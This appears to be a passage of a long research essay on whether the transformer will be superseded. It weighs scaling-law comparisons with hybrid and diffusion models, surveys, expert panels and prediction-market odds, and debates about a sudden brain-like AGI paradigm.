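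For a budget of $10^{22}$ operations, Gundlach's team projects a transformer gain of 352, while the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues puts it at 6.6. The estimates differ partly because the 2024 formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage and attributes much of the remaining improvement to the passage of time. If the transformer's lead grew with compute, that growth would appear in the formula as a steady stream of new ideas. Genewein and colleagues interpret the record this way, as an accumulation of many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

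The estimates agree better at the scales used when the transformer first appeared. Ho's team cites an OpenAI comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute. Gundlach's team cites another estimate of 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ operations, alongside its own estimate of 77. A gain in the tens therefore seems best supported for 2017. A gain of 20 to 77 times equals 16 to 23 months of growth in effective compute, or roughly three to four years of algorithmic progress. The figure of 352 is much less certain, though the direction of the effect is probably right.

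Scale dependence may be common. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach's team undercounts it because they give mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2. Two other studies that the essay cites put that gain at 7 and at 20, and growing with compute. Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% rate will therefore overestimate the improvement for anyone already building on a transformer.

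### Transformers against recurrent layers and hybrids

The best public test so far of a successor to the transformer compares two models with 7 billion weights. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in the same family as the one in Kimi K3. They trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens, keeping the settings as close to the original's as they could.

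The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a gain in data efficiency of about 1.5 times. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2 times. After a second stage of training, it scored higher than the transformer in every group of tests that the developers had used to build Olmo 3. On four held-out tests, it was clearly better on two and nearly tied on the other two, which covered programming and mathematics. The second stage was less well controlled than the first because the two models used somewhat different data and batch sizes.

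The hybrid's largest improvement was on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for the transformer. But that version of the hybrid also used a different method of extending the text length. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, still clearly ahead. The transformer remained better at 4,000 tokens.

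To see whether the advantage would grow, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They fitted the loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable across the three designs. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid had a significantly lower $B$, 83.7 against 94.9. A 12% difference sounds small, but it has to be raised to the power $1/0.22$, so the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to get the same data term. The team's projections from the freer fit put the saving in tokens at 1.3 for models with 1 billion weights, 1.7 at 7 billion and 1.9 at 70 billion. The purely recurrent model needed more data than the transformer at 1 billion weights and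 was projected to overtake it later.

These projections have wide margins of error. At $10^{22}$ operations, the hybrid's loss is expected to be 0.042 lower, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The result at full size is stronger evidence, even though it comes from a single pair of models.

Merrill's team explains the pattern by treating language as a very large number of separate small tasks, from common to rare. Transformers struggle with tasks that require following a changing state step by step, and recurrent layers struggle to recall exact details. A model that mixes the two can express both kinds of task, and some that neither can express alone. In the team's account, a design that can express more of the tasks learns more from each token, which improves the constants in the scaling law but doesn't change the exponents. They offer this as a hypothesis to test. If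 it is right, combining known kinds of layer will bring gains of around a factor of two, but won't change the rate at which performance improves with scale.

Ordinary improvements can bring gains close to a factor of two. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports an average gain of a factor of 1.58 across four model sizes from changing only how results pass between a transformer's layers. By that measure, replacing most of the attention layers was worth about as much as one good adjustment to the transformer.

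Hybrids also need less memory, which gives developers another reason to adopt them. At 32,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Merrill's configuration stores about 1 megabyte per conversation, compared with 128 megabytes for a common memory-saving form of full attention. Like the Kimi and Qwen models, Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H mix recurrent layers with attention. Jamba's recurrent layers are state-space layers, the family that includes Mamba. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models with linear attention have all kept some attention of the older kind, either over the whole text or over a sliding window. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V4.1 as compressing attention and making it selective instead of replacing it with recurrence. So developers have widely adopted recurrent layers as a component,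 while purely recurrent models remain confined to research and smaller releases.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models change the order in which text appears. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token after another. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, usually those it is most confident about. It learns to do this by restoring tokens hidden at random during training. The network is still a transformer, so only the training objective and the method of writing are new.

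Diffusion models are attractive because they are fast. Wang's team cites open-weight diffusion models that generate output about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones at similar accuracy, and commercial systems with reported speedups of up to ten times. The main objection has been the compute needed for training. A 2025 study found that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and many people assumed that figure applied to diffusion models in general.

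Wang and colleagues revisited the question with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion weights. Under the old scoring method, their masked diffusion model needed 17.8 times as much compute as the autoregressive one. That method averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, which nobody uses in practice. Scoring the same models in the order they actually use reduced the figure to 12.8.

Changes to the design reduced the multiple further. Most current diffusion models write in blocks from left to right and fill in blanks only within a block. Blocks of 32 tokens, together with a separate part of the network for the finished text, lowered the multiple to 7.8. Blocks of 8 tokens lowered it to 4.6, and blocks of 4 to 3.0. A block of one token would be autoregressive writing, so much of the gap closes because the diffusion model becomes more like an autoregressive one, and it loses some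 of its parallel speed in the process.

Diffusion doesn't seem to improve enough faster with compute to matter either. The fitted exponent is 0.066 for plain masked diffusion and 0.062 for autoregressive models. If that difference is real, the gap shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two designs would match after about seventeen such increases.

Loss may be the wrong thing to compare, though. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) found multiples of 14, 23 and 32 for three kinds of diffusion. They then trained one model of each kind and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model won all six tests of common sense and reading. But after further training on school mathematics problems, the diffusion model with a multiple of 23 solved 65.8% of a standard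 test set and the autoregressive model 62.9%, a difference of 38 problems out of 1,319, which could be luck. All the models wrote one token at a time in that test, so the diffusion model had no advantage in speed.

Nvidia has released large open-weight diffusion models with blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. Paying three to eight times as much for pretraining could be a reasonable trade for a developer that spends much more on serving users than on training.

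The table converts the main results into months of progress at the two rates used above.

| Comparison | Gain | At 10× a year | At 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over earlier designs (Ho and colleagues) | 7 | 10 months | 21 months |
| Transformer over LSTM at 2017 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 77 | 23 months | 47 months |
| Hybrid over transformer, equal loss (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2 months | 5 months |
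| Hybrid over transformer, equal MMLU score (Merrill and colleagues) | 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Diffusion in blocks of 4 against autoregressive (Wang and colleagues) | 1/3 | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
| Diffusion over the whole text against autoregressive (Wang and colleagues) | 1/12.8 | 13 months behind | 28 months behind |

### Designs built for puzzles

Some newer models are designed for reasoning and do much of it in internal numbers instead of written words, which affects how people can monitor them. In August 2026 the company Pathway published results for one such model, BDH-CQ, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway's researchers describe the model as up to 11 times cheaper to run than one of OpenAI's top models and speak of a "post-transformer"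 era.

The figure of 11 doesn't belong in the table because it compares the running costs of a specialised system and a general one on one kind of puzzle, while the other comparisons measure training with the task and data held fixed. A chess program is also specialised, and it beats a language model at chess for a tiny fraction of the cost. To count as a rival to the transformer, a design like this would have to learn from general text at several model sizes and show a competitive scaling curve.

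### Where the comparisons can mislead

Small tests can mislead in either direction. A design that improves steeply with scale may look poor at $10^{18}$ operations, and laboratories could discard it too early. Many other ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 and is cited by Epoch AI. Forethought gives the example of filtering training data, which helps small models but, according to one study, harms models trained with enough compute. Laboratories can reduce both errors by testing at several scales and looking at the trend, but this costs money. Wang's study used about 136,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, for models that are still far below the frontier.

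Most tests also favour transformers, because researchers have spent nine years finding good settings for them and a challenger usually inherits those settings. Merrill's team deliberately kept Olmo 3's settings wherever possible, which makes the comparison clean but may understate how well a hybrid could do with settings of its own. Poor settings have misled researchers about optimisers before. They long believed that transformers trained poorly with plain gradient descent, until a 2025 study that Gundlach's team cites found settings that almost closed the gap with other optimisers. The yardstick can be unfair as well, as the drop from 17.8 to 12.8 shows.

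Other advantages don't appear in a count of operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each of the public model recipes of 2019 to 2025 with each of the public text collections from the same years, in runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0, and better recipes only 3.7. But they warn against dismissing work on models, because its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible by preventing crashes, memory shortages and unstable learning. Similarly, the transformer's ability to process a whole text in parallel saved time on real chips, which a comparison at equal operations does not measure.

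Almost all of these studies also stop at pretraining. Both Epoch AI and Gundlach's team cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models, which kept the same architecture, improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as roughly 10 times more pretraining compute would have. That is more than the factor of 7 that Ho's team attributed to the transformer. A design that needed twice as much compute in pretraining but then learned much faster from rewards would come out ahead. Forethought finds no published work that measures how gains at this later stage change with compute.

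## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

Experiments can only compare designs that already exist. Forecasts about future designs have to rely on people's judgement, which researchers have collected through surveys, a standing expert panel and prediction markets. Most of these forecasts are about when AGI will arrive or whether current methods can reach it. Only a few are about whether the transformer will be replaced, and most of those have attracted very few forecasters.

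### The 76% who doubt scaling

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling existing AI systems would produce AGI. The report's phrase was "scaling up current AI approaches", which covers more than language models, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the finding only to large language models. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and roughly a fifth were students.

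The 76% is the share of respondents who think scaling is unlikely to succeed, not the probability of a paradigm shift. Someone who answers "unlikely" might mean a 30% chance or a 5% chance. If the other 24% of respondents would give scaling a 60% chance of success and all the doubters mean 30%, the average chance that scaling fails is $0.76 \times 0.70 + 0.24 \times 0.40$, or 63%. If the doubters all mean 5%, it is 82%.

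Even a firm belief that scaling will fail doesn't imply a shift. Developers might reach AGI by adding something to the transformer, such as better memory, or they might never reach it. The survey result also has no deadline attached, so a respondent who expects a new paradigm in 2090 counts the same as one who expects it next year. And a shift could happen without being necessary for AGI, simply because a new design is cheaper. The chance of a shift by some date is

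$$P(\text{shift}) = P(\text{needed})\,P(\text{shift}\mid\text{needed}) + P(\text{not needed})\,P(\text{shift}\mid\text{not needed})$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that the chance of a paradigm shift within five years is 40% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a shift within five years is then 34%. These numbers are invented. The AAAI survey is evidence only about the first one, the chance that AGI needs a new paradigm.

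On the prediction market website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In May 2026, the market *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* had only nine traders. They gave a 7% chance that transformers would reach AGI without a further breakthrough, 50% to transformers with further breakthroughs, 5% to another kind of large model such as Mamba or diffusion, and 38% to a paradigm shift. They agreed with the AAAI majority that more than scaling is needed, but thought an improved transformer was more likely than a paradigm shift.

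The AAAI sample may also lean towards doubt, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. About 31% answered on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), 36% on the gap between AI's image and reality, and just over 55% on reasoning. If AGI drew similar interest, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI report's chapter on hype, warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind.

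Many respondents may have doubted that larger neural networks are enough because they thought symbolic AI would also be needed. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI. They may be right, but a sample drawn from the big AI companies would probably have answered differently. All the answers also date from March 2025 or earlier.

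### An expert panel on the date of AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects probabilities and dates, which makes its answers easier to use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. About 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

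Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the organisers asked about AGI. They defined it as an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

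Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By that arithmetic, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (Medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply, so this is approximate.)

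These forecasts are about ability and cost, and a transformer could satisfy the definition as well as any other architecture. They matter for architecture mainly because a later date leaves more time for a shift. Under Lindy's law, the nine-year-old transformer has a 69% chance of lasting until 2030 but only a 27% chance of lasting until 2050. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 therefore has some reason to expect a transformer, while someone who accepts the panel's median date has reason to expect a different architecture. The same round also covered what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers could have revealed what the experts think about architecture, but the institute's summary omits them.

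The AGI question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has, so panellists are forecasting their colleagues' future opinions. This avoids the need for a perfect test of AGI, but it makes the results easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers to another question that depended on the panel's opinion.

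### Bets on the transformer

The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asked about architecture more directly. In November 2024, he invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to answer about thirty questions. One was how likely it was that the best AI system in 2027, and in 2030, would still be "recognizable as (a slight modification of)" the transformer-based language models of 2024.

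Carlini (2025) reported that his readers were almost certain transformers would still dominate in 2027 and highly confident that they would not in 2030. He remarked that three years isn't long for such a change, though he considered this one of the better-calibrated sets of answers. His readers were badly overconfident on other questions. When he asked for ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the ranges for one question were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

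Traders were less extreme on Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, which copies Carlini's question, though only four people had traded. In November 2025 they gave the transformer an 80% chance of lasting to the start of 2027 and a 52% chance of lasting to the start of 2030. These forecasts imply that if the transformer lasts to 2027, it has a 65% chance (52/80) of surviving the next three years. Lindy's law gives 75% for three years.

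The busiest market follows a bet between two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In April 2026, the 129 traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gave this a 64% chance. Metaculus, which combines people's forecasts without trading, has nearly the same question, written by users will_aldred and elifland. By October 2024, thirteen forecasters had given transformers a 72% chance. By November 2025 the figure had risen to 98%, according to a listing beside an older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020).

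Two more Manifold markets cover outcomes up to the end of 2027. In September 2025, ten traders on *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave a 63% chance that the best such model would have a transformer-like design. In April 2026, six traders on *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* put the chance of that at 15%.

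To compare forecasts over different periods, one can convert each into a yearly chance of replacement. If $p$ is the chance that transformers last another $t$ years, the yearly chance is $1-p^{1/t}$.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecasters | Transformers survive | Replacement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| will_aldred and elifland, to January 2027 | October 2024 | 13 | 72% | 14% |
| Metaculus, same question | November 2025 | not listed | 98% | 2% |
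| Manifold, Frankle–Rush bet, to January 2027 | April 2026 | 129 | 64% | 47% |
| Manifold, Carlini's question, to January 2027 | November 2025 | 4 | 80% | 18% |
| Manifold, Carlini's question, from 2027 to 2030 | November 2025 | 4 | 65% | 13% |
| Manifold, best model at the end of 2027 | September 2025 | 10 | 63% | 18% |
| Manifold, dominance until 2028 | April 2026 | 6 | 85% | 9% |

The 2% and the 47% refer to almost the same event, and five months of news can't explain the gap. I suspect few traders believed that transformers had a nearly even chance of being displaced within a year. More likely, many were unsure how the bet would be judged. In the comments, one asked whether hybrids such as Jamba count as transformers, and another complained that the page describing the bet has no details.

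The rules matter because the same design can count as a new architecture under one set and as a transformer under another. Diffusion language models are a new architecture under Carlini's criteria, but they count as transformer-like under the rules of the market on the best model of 2027. So do models that combine attention with recurrent layers or even capsule networks. Kimi K3, which has 69 recurrent layers, therefore clearly counts as a transformer in that market, while its status under Carlini's wording is debatable. If the best model is closed, its developer may never publish enough about the design to show whether it counts as a transformer.

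Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* has the opposite slant. A "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" counts as a new architecture if the model is also significantly better than earlier ones in some important respect. The estimated chance of this by the end of 2026 fell from 39% in September 2025, when Manifold showed six traders, to 28% in May 2026, when it showed 22. Two months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a judge could reasonably decide that it does or doesn't qualify.

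A market with clear rules can still have too little trading to be useful. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027* lists a real-money bet on whether a diffusion language model will top a specific public leaderboard. Only about $3,000 had been traded, none of it in the previous day.

Without the 2% and the 47%, the yearly rates in the table run from 9% to 18%. Over five years, that means a 38% to 63% chance of replacement, which includes the 42% estimate from past shifts. This agreement adds only a little independent evidence, because the forecasters probably had the same history in mind.

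### Individual estimates

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will turn out to have been the key paradigm. He counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of that paradigm, so the remaining 35% covers something more distinct. He gave the estimate in a discussion of an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He called it not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

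Greenblatt also estimated the chance that a new paradigm or large algorithmic advance would suddenly produce at least two years' worth of overall AI progress. His estimates were about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any point before extremely capable superintelligence. His threshold was perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute. The transformer's gain in 2017, somewhere in the tens of times, would have fallen well short of that, so someone can take a new paradigm seriously and still think a jump this large is unlikely.

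Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, was more sceptical about language models. In a comment on an essay by Zvi (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, he gave about a 20% chance that they scale to a transformative technology, and said he was surer than ever that they would not scale to AGI. His figure is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 65%, which assumes that AGI comes before 2035. If AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by then, Greenblatt's figure would imply a chance of $0.65 \times 0.30$, or about 20%, that language models reach AGI by 2035, so the two could agree on that number even if they disagreed about nearly all the reasons for it.

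People at the leading laboratories have mostly given opinions about architecture without probabilities. According to the Manifold page on AGI's architecture, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. He thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory, but expected large foundation models to be a key component. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, said when he left that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology of their kind.

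In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini 2025), written a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini said he would not be surprised if language models surpassed experts at most cognitive work within three to five years, or if they only improved in ordinary ways. He believed that some fundamental obstacle would eventually stop their exponential growth, but had no idea what it was. He was cautious partly because, between 2018 and 2021, he had regarded language models as toys with no practical use.

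### How the forecasts have turned out

A few questions about architecture have reached their deadlines. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* would resolve "no" only if a new design led the field and differed from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. Close calls would count in the transformer's favor. In December 2024, the market had 55 traders and gave a 68% probability that transformers would still lead. A year later, just before the deadline, the probability was 97%. On a similar Metaculus question from 2020, it rose from 85% to 94% between October 2024 and November 2025.

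The transformer did survive. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found only transformers among the ten best models on every major benchmark. Manifold's traders had given a 32% chance to a change that did not happen. That is weak evidence of bad judgement, because events with a 32% chance should fail to happen about two times in three.

Forecasters have erred in the other direction, and more clearly, when predicting what AI systems can do. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only fifteen problems, and a reader objected that the model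 had solved just five, up from one for the best earlier models. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

A new result also nearly reached the year-end forecasts while the round on AGI was still open. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with more than seven months left in the year, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

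Forecasters may have made both kinds of error because they underestimated how much more developers could get out of the current approach. If so, the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling deserve less weight than their number suggests, and the market odds of a near-term replacement may be somewhat too high. But AI systems that improve faster than expected could help researchers find a successor sooner.

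A more basic limit of the record is that nobody has yet had the chance to show they can predict a shift. Transformers have remained dominant since the first of these questions opened in July 2020, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have a perfect score.

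## Theoretical arguments for and against a sudden, stronger paradigm

Researchers absorbed most past paradigm shifts over several years. Byrnes, the safety researcher whose essay prompted Greenblatt's estimates, expects the next one to be far more abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually find a different learning algorithm that does, with little computation, little further research and almost no warning. He calls the result "brain-like AGI" and guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away. In a companion essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that such a system would be very hard to align, meaning to give the goals its developers want it to have.

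He estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. His argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he thinks language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Evolution changed this design little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet the same brain invented farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection to survival on the savannah. He concludes that an algorithm capable of these inventions exists,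 and that it must be fairly simple because its description fits in the genome.

The size of the genome only loosely limits how many separate inventions the brain could contain. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. One commenter on the essay thought that only about 1 megabyte of this codes for the brain, but even that has room for many inventions. Another suggested there might be twenty, each difficult to discover. Evolution works by local search, keeping small changes that help straight away, so each invention was probably useful before the others existed. Engineers who rediscovered them one at a time would then get a series of moderate improvements rather than a sudden jump.

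A third commenter answered that engineers may find the pieces in a different order. Inventors reached the modern steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have a useless machine until they add the last part. Byrnes accepts that the brain has many parts, but he thinks AI researchers already know about most of the useful ones and that the missing one is the cortex's algorithm.

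Perhaps they aren't missing it. Another critic doubted that anyone would recognise a familiar algorithm in something as strange as a brain, and cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The critic added that several rival designs, including Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it, and concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The controlled comparisons fit this, since replacing most attention layers with recurrent ones gained a factor of two at most. But all these designs learn by backpropagation from the same kind of text, so while their similar performance is good evidence that rearranging the layers achieves little, it is hardly any evidence about what a different learning rule would achieve.

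### Why nobody would have found it yet

One argument against a sudden paradigm shift is that companies spending billions on AI should already have found any far better algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, which fits what AI Impacts found. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, it had an elegant proof that was hard to find.

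A better example came in October 2026. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some way of setting $n$ variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Many results in computer science relied on this hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted. Anthropic then posted its own algorithm, which takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than $n$ (as $n/\log n$ does). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

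Specialists had missed a fast algorithm for a famous problem, but quickly simplified it once they knew it existed. This weakens the case for concluding that an algorithm doesn't exist because nobody has found it. It doesn't make a fast algorithm for learning likely, and a bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a speed-up on problems of practical size.

### How little computation would be enough

Byrnes guesses that a system as capable and as fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics chip, even for training. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so this would be about $2 \times 10^{22}$. He expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of their peak speed, ten H100s perform about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations in two weeks,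 so his figures roughly agree. A university could afford that, as could tens of thousands of other groups, and regulation that applies only to very large training runs would not cover them.

His estimate depends on contested opinions about what the brain computes. A commenter used a higher figure of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations for a human lifetime, or roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second over thirty years. A training run of this size cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. This cost helps explain why nobody has found the algorithm. If it takes a lifetime's worth of computation to reveal the algorithm's abilities, researchers have only recently been able to afford many attempts. But the commenter thought this argument alone could not justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, and put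 the chance at about 20% if current progress stalls.

A sceptic asked why the benchmark should be one lifetime rather than the whole of evolution, which had access to far more data. A lifetime is a reasonable guide to the resources needed to run the finished algorithm once, while evolution's much longer search is closer to what is needed to find it. Human researchers should search far more efficiently than evolution did.

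Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that the first version of a new method is usually inefficient, and that an early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. If so, the new paradigm would first matter inside large organisations, where governments and competitors are more likely to notice it.

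### Whether imitation has a ceiling

During pretraining, a model that observes a word in some context learns to output that word in the same context. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts this with people, who update their expectations when they hear a sentence but repeat it only if they have a reason to. Byrnes thinks that imitation brings abilities quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch but would have no such ceiling. He notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no language would not.

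Language models also learn from rewards, of course. Byrnes considers this a small part of their ability, and gives an example with partly invented numbers. A random network might write a correct proof of some difficult theorem with probability $10^{-50}$, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a model trained further on rewards with probability 30%. In bits, the two improvements are

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

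so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the total. But after those 156 bits the model still fails 999 times in 1,000, and the last 8 are what make it useful. The calculation measures how far a model has come from random output, which is a poor guide to how much further it can go.

Mathematical results from 2026 are much better evidence about that. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but improved a related result. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them lie where Riemann expected. Anthropic reports that Claude raised this to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research.

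On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody has yet found an elegant proof of the kind Byrnes had in mind, if one exists.

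Nobody knew this proof before, so existing human knowledge can't be the ceiling. There could still be a higher ceiling if models can only go as far as human concepts and guidance take them. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge chose the route, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. However, he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

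Other results needed less guidance. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026). OpenAI also directed 10,000 autonomous agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But Kakaes notes in *Transformation* that a long research programme had made that result possible.

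Byrnes had an answer by the summer of 2026, before the biggest of these results. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained on games against itself, overtook centuries of human knowledge of Go within days, whereas language models, in his view, absorb what people have built and extend it slightly. The Riemann proof fits this description in one way, because it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. But if "slightly" includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, the limit on language models is too high to offer much reassurance, or to give developers much reason to look for another paradigm. The proofs are weaker evidence about work that no computer can check, such as Byrnes's own test for AGI, which is to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

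### How fast the jump would be

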